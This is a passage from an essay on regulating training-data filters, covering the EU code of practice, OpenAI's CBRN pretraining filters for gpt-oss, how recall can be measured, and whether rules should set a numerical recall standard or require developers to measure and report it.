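Safety commitments about weapons mostly concern what a model can do. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice applies to the most capable models. Its signatories define which levels of risk they consider acceptable, test their models and take measures to stay within those levels. The chapter lists filtering and cleaning the training data as one possible measure, along with others such as monitoring users' questions and the model's answers. It sets no minimum recall for the filter. The code's documentation form asks developers to describe how they detect unsuitable data, including child abuse images, but doesn't require them to report an error rate.

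OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, the open-weight model discussed earlier, is similar. According to the passage quoted in Goldman (2025), *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, OpenAI filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, by "reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o", an earlier OpenAI model. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The passage doesn't report the filters' recall or precision, or how many documents they removed. Even if the filters worked well on GPT-4o's training data, they might not have worked as well on the data used for gpt-oss.

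OpenAI based its decision to release the gpt-oss weights on a test of the model as well as on the filter. It trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology, and judged that the result stayed below the level that its safety framework treats as high risk. Meeting this kind of commitment doesn't require high recall, since a model with limited abilities can pass after poor filtering. High recall doesn't guarantee a pass either, because a strong model can work out the missing facts even after perfect filtering. The recall that was enough for one model may be too low for the next, so the developer has to repeat the test on each new model even if the filter and the corpus stay the same.

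The recall figures that do exist for weapons-related filters, such as the 98% in *Deep Ignorance*, come from research papers and are not commitments.

According to Goldman, Stella Biderman says that companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. Copyright risk makes it harder to combine the duties described here, because a developer who publishes enough about its corpus to let outsiders check a weapons filter may also help publishers find their articles in it.

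### Whether the rules should set a number

A numerical standard would make the duties easier to enforce, and developers would know when they had done enough. Under a duty of effort, regulators can compare what a developer did with what others do, but they cannot tell whether a well-documented filter catches most of its targets or hardly any. The orders against Clearview have this weakness because they require best efforts but set no error rate. Privacy World observes that the kind of standard determines what an authority can punish, what a claimant has to prove, and whether companies invest in documentation or in collecting less.

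A company that trains large models can afford the labeling needed to test a filter's recall. In the one-billion-document example, about 150,000 labels would normally be enough to guarantee a recall of 95% for a filter whose true recall is 98%. At 30 seconds each, they would take 1,250 hours. Biderman also rejects the idea that the data is too large to examine, and told Goldman that OpenAI especially likes to describe its data as "unfathomably large" and that it is important to keep demonstrating that this is wrong.

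There are better arguments against a single pass mark:

- **The wrong measure can be worthless.** A limit on the share of bad items can be met without any filter when the targets are rare, as in the Chinese example.
- **The category may be too vague to count.** Two careful reviewers can disagree about whether "my knee hurts again" is health data, and a measured recall of 95% could become 80% under a broader definition.
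- **Developers would aim at the test.** Whoever chooses the test items would largely choose the result.
- **Misses are not equally harmful.** One clear set of instructions for making a pathogen may matter more than a thousand textbook pages, but each document counts as one.
- **A fixed number ages badly.** A demanding figure today may be an easy one in three years, whereas a duty to follow the state of the art rises by itself.
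- **Pressure for recall lowers precision.** Developers would remove more harmless text, and past filters have removed disproportionately much by and about minorities.

The strength of these arguments depends on the category. Where a filter uses reliable labels or a list of known items, as with messages from a connected mailbox, catalogued abuse images or websites with a robots.txt rule, a regulator could reasonably require almost perfect recall and test it with planted items. For hazardous knowledge, a limit on the model's abilities addresses the harm better. For health data and other categories that only a classifier can find, a universal pass mark would be premature, because nobody has yet agreed on the definitions or measured how well good filters work on real web pages.

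A duty to measure and report recall would avoid most of these problems. Developers would have to report the sampling figures described earlier, their definition of the category, and how reliably their reviewers recognised targets. If the EDPB adopts its draft, developers would have to be able to show that their measures are effective, so European regulators could probably ask for this information without a new law.
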